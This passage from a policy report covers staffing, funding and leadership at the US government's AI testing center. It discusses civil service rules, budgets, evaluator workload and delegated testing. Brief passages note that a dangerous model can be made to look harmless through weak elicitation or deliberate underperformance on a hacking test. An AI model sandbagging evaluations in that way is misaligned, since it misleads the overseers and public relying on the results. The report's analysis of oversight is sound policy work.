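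The center soon published test results under its new name, comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones and examining their possible effects on national security. In September 2025, OpenAI credited the center with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them within one business day.

Staff seem to have cooperated with the conversion, but cooperating was fairly easy. Somebody who tested models' hacking skills in May could do almost the same work in July. Staff who cared about safety may have reinterpreted the new mission by presenting some of their safety work as national security work, but the mission explicitly included those tests. Their response to an order to stop looking for dangerous capabilities would have revealed much more about their attitudes.

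The clearest restrictions came later, from officials above the center. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why, according to Transformer. The order to stop publishing assessments followed in June. Someone who judged the center by its published reports, as Wood and Waterman counted agencies' output, would have seen a sudden drop and might have blamed the testers.

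### Schedule Policy/Career

A manager who wants to dismiss an experienced career employee normally has to give written notice, let the employee respond, and defend the decision if the employee appeals. Appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body outside the employee's agency. Political appointees don't have these protections.

Schedule Policy/Career takes job protections away from some career staff whose work influences policy. Trump first tried this in October 2020, under the name Schedule F, and Biden soon canceled it. Trump revived the idea on his first day back in office. On February 5, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule that took effect on March 9. The agency estimated that about 50,000 employees, or 2 percent of the federal workforce, would eventually move into the new category.

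On June 3, Trump ordered the reclassification of a first large group of close to 8,000 positions (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry out the order (Wagner, 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The positions were in 54 agencies, and about 97 percent were in senior leadership or at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science*).

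These employees can now lose their jobs without advance written notice or a chance to respond, and they can't appeal to the board. If they say they were punished for whistleblowing, their own agency investigates the complaint instead of the Office of Special Counsel, which normally handles such cases.

Opponents are challenging the policy in court. Luhby (*Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers*, 2026) reported in February that more than 30 unions, advocacy groups and others had sued over the 2025 order and promised to fight the rule as well. No court had stopped the rule by June, when agencies began to use it on a large scale.

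A separate dispute could affect far more people. The administration has fired some career officials by relying directly on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, which it argues civil service law unlawfully limits. In June 2026, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear one challenge instead of leaving it to the usual three judges (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration in a different case (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts eventually accept the administration's argument, an AI evaluator could lose her civil service protection even if nobody reclassifies her job.

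Schedule Policy/Career itself probably doesn't cover most evaluators. Running a test and recording the score isn't obviously policy work, and most technical staff are below the senior grades that make up nearly all of the first group. But an official who decides which models to test, drafts agreements with developers or advises the White House would fit the description much better. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that the change could affect up to 816 positions supporting federal science. It is unclear whether any of those positions are at the AI testing center.

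A tester's own job protection does not ensure that a bad result reaches the secretary if her boss can lose his job for passing it on. Many AI specialists are also recent hires, and new federal employees normally have limited appeal rights during their first year or two. Protecting the career civil service would do little for them unless Congress also protected staff on trial periods and temporary appointments.

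### Obstruction and unwelcome findings

The administration says it needs the new category because staff who ignore elected leaders face no consequences. Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, wrote that most civil servants carry out the law faithfully but others "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies, according to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. The rule also says that supervisors find it very hard to remove people for misconduct or poor work.

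The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* collected examples from Trump's first-term appointees. They said that Education Department staff drafted regulations that would never survive in court or that departed from the department's goals, so appointees had to write most of the text themselves. This may have been obstruction, but the accounts come from one side, and staff can also write a bad draft because they lack the skill or because the policy is hard to defend legally. The institute, which supports Trump's policies, also says that most career employees follow their instructions.

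Opponents worry that leaders will use the category to replace experts with loyal supporters, as Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes effective government, argued when the rule came out. The rule forbids political discrimination, mass layoffs through the new category, and retaliation against whistleblowers. But National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion article, objects that the agency's own general counsel or a similar official may decide whether the agency complied.

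The research supports parts of both arguments. Kupor is right that political disagreement can do harm, as the procurement study found. But if low morale causes much of that harm, making staff easier to fire may not help. Golden's interviews suggest that widespread obstruction is uncommon even when staff have job protection. They also show that frightened officials tend to keep quiet, which is the danger that concerns Stier's side.

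The case for protection is stronger for AI testing. A leader can usually see that a tester has refused to do an evaluation, but may never learn that she has softened one. Congress could shorten the dismissal process for staff who refuse lawful instructions and still let an outside body hear their appeals. This would make it faster to dismiss the fourth tester in the hospital case if he simply refused to work, without making it risky for him to say that the test was bad.

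### Getting cooperation without losing advice

Managers don't need a new law to improve how staff respond. The easiest step is to show testers an instruction before it becomes final and ask what they can't do by the deadline and which results might mislead the person who wants them. In the hospital case, this would have exposed the weak simulation a month earlier. Golden also favors more discussion inside agencies, because the appointees she studied often got compliance but wasted their staff's knowledge. But Kennedy and Rudalevige's research on executive orders suggests that helping to draft an instruction often doesn't make an agency more likely to act on it. The main reason to consult testers is therefore to get a better instruction, though it may also make them more enthusiastic about carrying it out.

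Written priorities help when two urgent tasks need the same people. On one page, a manager can set out which report comes first, which work can be late, who can change the order, and what counts as finished. This also makes resistance easier to recognize, since an employee can no longer claim that another task was more important. The best evidence is indirect, because Kennedy and Rudalevige's finding about specific instructions concerns presidents' orders to agencies, not a manager's instructions to a small team of testers.

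Staff also need a way to disagree without leaking or refusing to work. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission struggled to be heard. The commission later created a formal process in which a panel reviews an employee's technical disagreement. A testing center could let an evaluator attach a short dissent to a report, require a written reply within a week, and send both to the official who asked for the test. The inspector's case shows why such a process might be useful, but one case can't show how often it would prevent a mistake. The process won't work if people who use it stop getting good assignments.

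Keeping key experts is most urgent in the first weeks. Bolton and colleagues found that senior departures were highest in a president's first year, and that staff were less likely to leave agencies whose subjects the president talked about. The attention itself may not be why they stayed, because a president's favorite agencies may also get more money. Still, a new leader can meet the few people whose departure would stop an important test, tell them which work will continue, and ask what would make them leave. Each should also teach a colleague to run that test, since some will leave anyway.

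## Building technical expertise and enough staff

Even a testing center that kept all its current experts would need more people if its mandate grew, and they couldn't all be testers. A frontier AI overseer has six kinds of work to staff:

| Work | What it involves | Could existing government staff do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Designing and running tests, for example of whether a model can help plan a chemical attack | Partly. Government chemists know the danger, but most need a machine-learning colleague to build the test |
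| Elicitation | Getting a model to show its full ability by giving it better tools, instructions or extra training | Rarely. Most people who have done it work for AI companies or small research groups |
| Security | Attacking a model's safeguards, and protecting the model from theft while the government has it | Often, after some training, especially at the NSA and CISA |
| Law | Writing access agreements, protecting trade secrets and defending decisions in court | Yes. An agency lawyer can pick up the technical vocabulary on the job |
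| Investigation | Finding out whether a company hid a result or broke a rule | Partly. Export or fraud investigators can collect evidence but need help reading a model's training records |
| Secure computing | Running large models on machines that outsiders can't reach | Partly. Many IT staff have security clearances, but few have run large AI systems |

The last column is a judgment about typical staff, and some individuals will be exceptions.

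Elicitation is probably the most dangerous skill to lack, because a clumsy tester can make a capable model look harmless. Models often do much better with scaffolding, software that lets them use tools, keep notes and try again. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, points out that evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it really failed or the question was faulty. A good software engineer from another agency could learn to run a finished test fairly quickly, but an agency starting from nothing should first recruit somebody who has done elicitation before to train the others.

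The government's hiring plan for the center emphasizes research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts there, including ten for AI research and evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. None is for a lawyer or an investigator, which makes sense because the center can't compel anyone. Only two are for physical scientists, so the center would still have to borrow expertise in biological and chemical weapons from other departments.

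NIST expects the 34 posts to be vacant for about a quarter of the first year, so it counts them as 25 full-time staff.

### Six times or eight times

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. The Institute for Progress calculates the center's 2026 funding as about $15 million by spreading the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

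The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. That is about $88 million if a pound is worth $1.33, an assumed rate. Transformer reported that the British institute had "almost six times" the American center's funding, while Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The loan explains most of the difference:

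| American figure | British budget as a multiple of it |
|---|---|
| $15 million, with half of the loan | 5.9 |
| $11 million, the base in NIST's budget request | 8.0 |
| $10 million, the appropriation alone | 8.8 |

The larger multiples are the better guide to fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, because the loan covered the two previous years. Congress was slow to settle the new figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's use on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

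Both multiples may exaggerate the gap in expertise, because the American center can draw on colleagues elsewhere at NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) lists the $10 million as part of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. The rest of that money pays for people who know a lot about measuring AI, though they don't normally test unreleased models for dangerous abilities.

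The president asked for $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, probably because its figure is the increase over the 2026 appropriation, whereas the formal request started from a base already adjusted for inflation.

H.R. 9363 would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year, less than the president requested. Transformer attributed the lower figure to a House procedural rule that capped what the bill could authorize. An authorization sets the amount Congress expects to provide, but the center can't spend anything until a separate appropriations act supplies the money.

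Obernolte told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". He had admitted during the committee's work on the bill that nobody could yet know the exact amount. The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure, $84 million a year, by estimating the cost of the staff, contracts and computers needed for each task that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center. It estimated $26 million a year for a limited center that could run basic tests of new models but do little with industry or other governments.

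The $84 million is close to the British budget, but this is weak confirmation because the think tank used British staffing levels as a benchmark. It also consulted evaluation organizations, which have reasons to think evaluation deserves more money. The think tank's comparison by size of government would put U.S. spending at $850 million a year, but this is less useful because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with a bigger budget.

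British funding is also rising. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. If the government spread this over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year to a budget of £66 million.

### Staff, pay, computers and models

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. Transformer reported that summer that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the American center, which implies that the center had fewer than 67. Several people have left the center since then, including its director.

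Britain's AI Security Institute pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants earn, but not dramatically more than the American government pays. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, gives a usual range of £65,000 to £145,000, or about $86,000 to $193,000. These figures combine a normal salary with a technical allowance, which at the top level adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605. NIST's request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 for each new scientist and engineer. London salaries are generally lower than those in San Francisco, though, so the British offer is probably more competitive in its local market.

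Britain's AI Security Institute also has a larger pool of applicants. It says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. American civil service jobs normally require citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers who live in the United States. The center has some ways around this, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as well as federal hiring.

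Spending on computing is harder to compare. The British advertisement mentions "ample compute", but its purpose is to recruit. The think tank's $84 million plan includes roughly $6 million a year for computing. NIST's request doesn't separate computing from other costs. Less than a third of the $16 million increase would go to pay and benefits, and the rest to research contracts, equipment and other services.

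Neither country can compel developers to hand over unreleased models, though the British institute advertises access to several. Government agencies can lack access even after a model is announced. According to the Institute for Progress, CISA still couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the release.

### How many evaluators 20 models would need

A rough calculation shows why it matters whether a center has 15 evaluators or 30. Assume that it tests 20 models a year and that each test takes eight evaluators four weeks. These figures are simplified for the arithmetic, and a quick check of a small update might take two people only a few days.

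The year's work is 20 × 8 × 4, or 640 evaluator-weeks. A full-time employee might be available for 44 weeks a year after vacations, illness and training. The center therefore needs 640 ÷ 44, or about 15 people.

A team of 15 is enough only if the models arrive spaced out. If four arrive together, the center needs 32 evaluators at once, and a team of 15 would take about eight and a half weeks to test all four. Under the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409, the team would be about halfway through testing when the developers' trusted partners received the models.

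Longer tests increase the permanent staff the center needs:

| Length of each test | Evaluator-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators, rounded up | Average number of models under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 320 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 4 weeks | 640 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 8 weeks | 1,280 | 30 | 3.1 |
| 12 weeks | 1,920 | 44 | 4.6 |

Four new models arriving together would need 32 evaluators, however long the tests took. With 12-week tests, though, the center would already be testing four or five models in an ordinary week, and a sudden group of releases would add to that workload.

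Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are likely to take more time. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Evaluators who don't examine every step can miss a serious mistake. Evaluators can use other AI models to search the records of those steps, but somebody still has to check for mistakes the search missed.

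Staff also have to build the tests before they can run them. The Institute for Progress expects the center to do most of the building early and then move people to running tests, because it thinks a good test can last many years. That seems optimistic for tests of ability, which stop being informative once every new model passes them.

The think tank estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, 15 evaluators would cost about $5.3 million and 32 would cost $11.2 million, more than the center's whole appropriation. The administration's targets are lower than 20 models. Before the June ban on publishing assessments, NIST expected the center to publish eight test reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, although the center could also test models without publishing the results.

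### CISA lost staff faster than it could replace them

CISA took on its part of Executive Order 14409 after losing about a third of its workforce. Roughly 1,000 people left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. About 600 took a buyout, and nearly all of the agency's senior officials had left by June 2025. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the agency also dismissed members of its red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses. These recent hires had little job protection, but their experience is close to what an AI testing office needs.

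Rebuilding took much longer:

- In March 2026, the acting director said the agency was looking for about 300 people in critical roles.
- In June, the homeland security secretary estimated that it needed about 600 more employees, and said hiring them could take a year.
- In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances.
- In late November, the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people, expected more than 400 others in the coming months, and had waived its usual hiring limits.

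By then, CISA had gained about one new employee for every five it had lost. It still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a November 19 congressional hearing and reported by MeriTalk. Those figures may be slightly out of date, or other departures may have offset the new hires.

CISA's experience is limited evidence of how fast an agency can recover, because the administration wanted CISA to be smaller. It proposed eliminating 1,083 of the agency's 3,732 positions, so for much of the period it wasn't trying to replace people. The queue of 250 people waiting for clearances is better evidence, because they had already agreed to join. An AI testing office that handles secret threat information would face the same delay, and its strongest candidates would have other offers while they waited.

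The cuts may also have made government jobs less attractive. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, told Bhakta that the treatment of federal employees would deter the people CISA now wants to hire. Recruitment elsewhere suggests he may be too pessimistic. The US Tech Force, a federal program that recruits technologists for limited terms, hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers in less than a year, according to the White House. But they work across the government, and an engineer who can repair a payment system may not know how to test a frontier model. The program's planned expansion for cybersecurity specialists should help CISA more than CAISSI.

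### Higher pay, short tours and borrowed staff

Special pay is the simplest remedy. The Institute for Progress thinks the center should pay most technical staff at about the top of the ordinary federal scale, $195,200 in Washington, and senior researchers more. NIST already has special authorities that would allow this. The British allowance shows that a government can pay for a scarce skill without promoting people into management. An experienced researcher there can earn £145,000, which is more than the director's starting salary of £100,000.

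Paying AI specialists much more than their colleagues can annoy those who do equally difficult work in less fashionable subjects. The higher salaries also don't come close to what leading AI companies offer their best researchers. Higher pay is still worth offering, because many candidates will accept some loss of income for work they value, and an extra $40,000 may decide whether they can afford a house near the office.

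Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, favors "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government for a limited period. Someone unwilling to leave industry permanently might leave for two years, and would bring recent knowledge of how companies build models. The disadvantage is that new staff constantly need training. A team of 15 people who each stayed two years would lose seven or eight a year. If each newcomer needed three months to become useful, the center would need about 17 people to do the work of 15.

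Tours also create conflicts of interest with evaluators' past and future employers. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own its shares, and one who hopes to work there may not want to embarrass it. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so the center can require evaluators to sell their shares or have them test other companies' models. It could also forbid them to join a company within a year of testing its model. A ban on joining any AI company would be safer but would drive away most of the people worth hiring. Keeping permanent staff in charge of each test, and having a second person repeat the important parts, would protect the results while deterring fewer recruits.

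Secondments let the center borrow employees of other federal agencies and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, of universities and some other outside bodies. This is a good way to get a weapons chemist for a two-month test. But the lender can ask for its employee back when it is busy, which may be when the center is busy too. The Institute for Progress considers such arrangements useful stopgaps that wouldn't be enough to staff even its limited center.

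The loyalty of staff on loan to an agency depends a good deal on who pays their salaries. An engineer on loan from OpenAI might treat Anthropic fairly, but Anthropic would have no reason to believe it. Agencies can avoid most of this problem by borrowing staff from universities and national laboratories that don't depend on a developer's grants.

### Contractors for busy months

Contractors are the best way to handle four models arriving for testing at once. A center with 15 evaluators could keep a standing contract with an outside firm to supply 17 more for a month, instead of paying 32 people all year. The firm would need to complete security checks in advance, because a clearance that took three months would come too late for a 30-day test. Federal law also allows other agencies to pay the center for evaluations, and those payments would help cover the cost of keeping the contract in place.

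The few firms with suitable skills may also work for developers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit the firms' access and stop using them. A firm that wants more work from a developer has a reason to soften its findings about that developer in a government report. The center could exclude any firm that the developer had recently paid, though that might leave nobody to hire. A more workable rule would require firms to disclose their clients, let the center choose the tests, and have the center's own evaluators repeat a few of them, with no way for the contractor to predict which ones.

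Agencies need capable permanent staff to turn outside experts' advice into decisions, just as the FDA needed its own staff to act on outside panels' opinions on old drugs.

### Fees from developers, on the model of drug fees

The FDA later got steadier funding from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines for reviewing most applications. Congress has renewed the arrangement about every five years, each time after the agency negotiated new goals with the industry. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application, and fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

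The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Having more reviewers probably explains a good part of this drop, but the deadlines and improvements in companies' applications came at around the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the money.

The accountability office also found that the law had reduced the share of FDA funding available for other work. Congress had required the agency to keep spending part of its ordinary appropriation on drug review, so that lawmakers couldn't replace that money with fees. When the appropriation didn't rise enough, less was left for other programs. Until 2002, the agency couldn't use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. An AI fee law should therefore fund testing after release as well as before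 it.

Critics argue that fees make a regulator treat companies as customers. The deadlines may matter more than the money. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and reviewers may have left the hardest cases until last. But the finding is another reason to let an AI regulator pause a review deadline, as Kelsey could.

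The FDA's defenders can reply that it collects the application fee before it decides, and still rejects applications. Patients also gain when a good drug reaches them a year earlier. Fees don't have to give companies control of the budget, and Congress could reduce their influence further by charging every large AI developer an annual fee based on its size. The regulator's income then wouldn't depend on how many models it approved or how favorably it treated any one applicant.

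A fee of $1 million for each of 20 models would raise $20 million a year, as much as H.R. 9363 would authorize. The fee would be small for leading developers but perhaps large for universities and startups, so the law could exempt them. The fee wouldn't work while testing is voluntary, because a company could avoid paying by declining the test.

Donations from industry are easier to arrange than compulsory fees but harder to defend. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund fellowships and other work at NIST. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. That gift makes sense because the lab will use AI to detect biological threats. It would be harder to justify at a center that evaluated those companies'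 models, because they could stop giving after a bad result, which they couldn't do with a compulsory fee.

### Delegated testing and the Boeing 737 MAX

The cheapest way to fill a staff shortage is to let developers do the testing themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done something similar for decades by authorizing some aircraft manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf while the companies continue to pay them. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

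Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the system more powerful so that it could also act at low speeds, but FAA engineers didn't fully understand the change. A single faulty sensor could trigger the system, and this happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

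The FAA delegated more work to Boeing's unit as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it first left the unit 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had left it 79 of 91. House investigators later published an internal Boeing survey from that year. The employees surveyed were supposed to represent the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers, and 39 percent of those who answered reported undue pressure.

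The crashes cannot be blamed on delegation alone. Boeing's poor design and incomplete explanations might have misled even a larger government office. Commercial flying had also become very safe under the same general system. The FAA's acting administrator told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

In 2020, Congress let the FAA continue delegating work to company employees but changed the terms. The law addressed the employees' conflict of interest by giving the FAA more control over which of them could act for it and by penalizing manufacturers that interfered with them. It also addressed the FAA's limited knowledge of what it had delegated by requiring companies to give the agency more information about safety-critical systems.

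Delegated AI testing would have the same two problems, and the second would probably be worse. Aviation engineers largely agree on how to test a wing, so an FAA official can check whether Boeing followed the method. AI evaluators are still working out their methods, and a developer's employee who wanted a low score on a hacking test could get one by not trying very hard. Licensed outside auditors, as in the Great American AI Act draft, would be more independent of the developer's managers, but they would still have a reason to please the developer if it chose and paid them.

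A small agency could reasonably let developers run routine tests on minor updates, while choosing the questions itself and repeating a sample of the tests. It should do its own elicitation for the most dangerous abilities and require developers to report any change that makes a model more capable after the test. Some of the agency's 15 evaluators would then need time to read those reports, because an overworked official could easily miss a detail like Boeing's low-speed change.

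## Appointing leaders and protecting technical judgment

A testing center can have enough skilled evaluators and still make no difference, because its leader decides what happens to their work. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can break into widely used banking software. Her director chose which model she would test, and decides whether to publish her report and whether to ask for money to test the next version. Only the director is likely to know the treasury secretary well enough to call him that evening. If the center has no power over the developer, somebody higher up has to decide whether to act, perhaps without having read the report.

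The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos shows how much access to decision-makers matters. According to Transformer, Politico's list of officials who weighed in on the first White House response included the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and several presidential aides, but nobody from CAISI. Chris Fall, who then led the center, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to Anthropic's models.

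### CAISI's directors and unpublished reports

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Fall replaced him but resigned in July. The head of NIST then also became the center's acting director. On November 8, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

Publication of assessments stopped in June, while Fall was in charge, and members of Congress began asking about it in August. Testing seems to have continued. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through a voluntary process managed within Commerce.

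The center's reporting line is harder to establish. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials, including those quoted in an October report by The Information. CNA, a Singapore news outlet, carried Reuters' account of that report.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Burns lost the job within days, and Fall left after a few months | Several outlets report this as fact |
| The White House removed Burns partly because it dislikes Anthropic | Transformer relays this explanation without naming anyone who gave it |
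| The center stopped publishing assessments | Visible from outside, though nobody has publicly explained why |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center in about April | One unnamed senior Commerce official |
| Three senior staff would move to the White House | One unnamed White House official |
| Staff recently received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

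The two White House officials were Michael Kratsios, the science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The Commerce official implied that their involvement was Lutnick's idea, while the White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Each account favors the speaker's own side, but both describe the White House taking a larger part in running the center. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House didn't respond to specific questions.

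### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other senior members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

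The force has 120 days to report to the president. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The White House had not released the force's charter in detail, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relayed accounts of it. The report would cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It would also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

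The members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had privately encouraged some oversight, while Michael worried that it would slow companies down, as did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an outside participant in the force. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete, and that the force might suggest dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

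Clayton's appointment could also change who tests models. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cited a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating models. These agencies know a lot about foreign hackers but publish little. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

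The force's most concrete work so far concerns the companies' own controls. On December 3, administration officials met with companies that had signed the September accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. These dates make the accord easier to check, but they don't determine what government testers should do once every large developer has its own auditor.

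### A new national cyber director

The plan for CAISSI's officials to report to Cairncross lasted about five weeks at most. He lost his post on November 19, after a series of technology failures that hit Microsoft, airlines and several large banks. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him in an acting capacity.

Early accounts of Cairncross's departure conflicted. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he was leaving to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) cited two White House officials who said Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed him out for lacking strong cyber credentials. Trump supported the second account the next day, saying at a press conference that he hadn't thought Cairncross was good enough, according to Mediafax's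 Romanian report *„Nu era suficient de bun“*.

IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026) quotes written answers to the Senate in which Cairncross admitted that he lacked technical training and pointed to his management experience instead. Senators still confirmed him in August 2025, by 59 votes to 35. No verified evidence links his decisions to the outages. Experts told Reuters that companies had probably caused many of them by rushing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026).

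Davies has run cybersecurity at large companies, including Unilever. That should help her understand a test report, though testing frontier models is a different specialty. She also takes over the June order on models' cyber capabilities, which Cairncross had been implementing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* said it was unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job.

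Davies needs Senate confirmation to hold the post permanently, and Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, is also unconfirmed and faced hard questions from senators about staff cuts. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, Sabin (2026) called the situation a leadership vacuum.

Miller is reorganizing the White House at the same time. He took over from Wiles in November and sent staff a memo that lets cabinet secretaries speak for their own departments, according to Hindustan Times' *Chief of Staff Stephen Miller reshapes White House hierarchy*. The memo also aims to give each policy job to one person and avoid overlaps. The testing center doesn't fit that plan well, because it belongs to Commerce, has NIST's head as acting director and may answer to two White House offices. If Lutnick can now speak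 for his department, he could let the center publish again. If he tried and failed, that would suggest the White House was responsible for the halt.

### Influence or interference

Supporters of moving evaluators closer to the president can cite Mythos. Fall's staff seem to have tested one of the disputed models, but other people made the decision. An evaluator who worked near Kratsios could correct a mistaken claim before the president acted on it, and might get funding more easily. The center has also had few allies. Commerce has many other interests, and its secretary may not want to spend his time with the president arguing for a $10 million office.

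Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer found that the institute seemed to have more influence across government than CAISI. But the British institute also has much more money and staff, so its influence may have little to do with Leung's second job.

Critics fear that officials near the president would have motive and opportunity to change a finding. The administration has promised to keep America ahead in AI, and the chief executives of several developers can reach Trump directly. A director who reported a serious flaw in an American model might embarrass the president and a company he had just praised. Whatever its cause, Burns's removal also gave future directors a reason to be careful.

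The publication halt doesn't settle the argument. It came four months before the reported plan to move the center's officials, so the move can't have caused it. But if the Commerce official is right about Lutnick's invitation, the White House was already helping to manage the center when publication stopped.

Some evidence would favor one side more clearly:

- If the move brings influence, evaluators should be in the room before decisions about models, and some decisions should change because of what they say.
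- The next budget request should also be larger than the $27 million that the president had already asked for before the October reports.
- If officials are suppressing findings, alarming results about American models should take longer to appear than equally alarming results about Chinese ones.
- Conclusions should also disappear between the evaluators' last draft and the final report, with no technical reason on file.

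The comparison with Chinese models is useful because a report on how a model can attack a bank needs security review wherever the model was built. Caution could explain a delay in reports on both countries' models, but not easily a delay only in reports on American ones. Outsiders could make this comparison only if the center published at least short summaries of both sets of reports.

Both sides may prove right. An evaluator could join the president's meetings but lose the freedom to publish. That might leave the president better off, but hospitals, foreign governments and the public would know less than before.

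### Appointees, career managers and empty posts

Political scientist David Lewis, who worked on the study of federal staff turnover, also examined whether appointees run programs worse than career managers do. His *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used scores that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to about 600 federal programs. The office graded each program from 0 to 100 on its purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the score.

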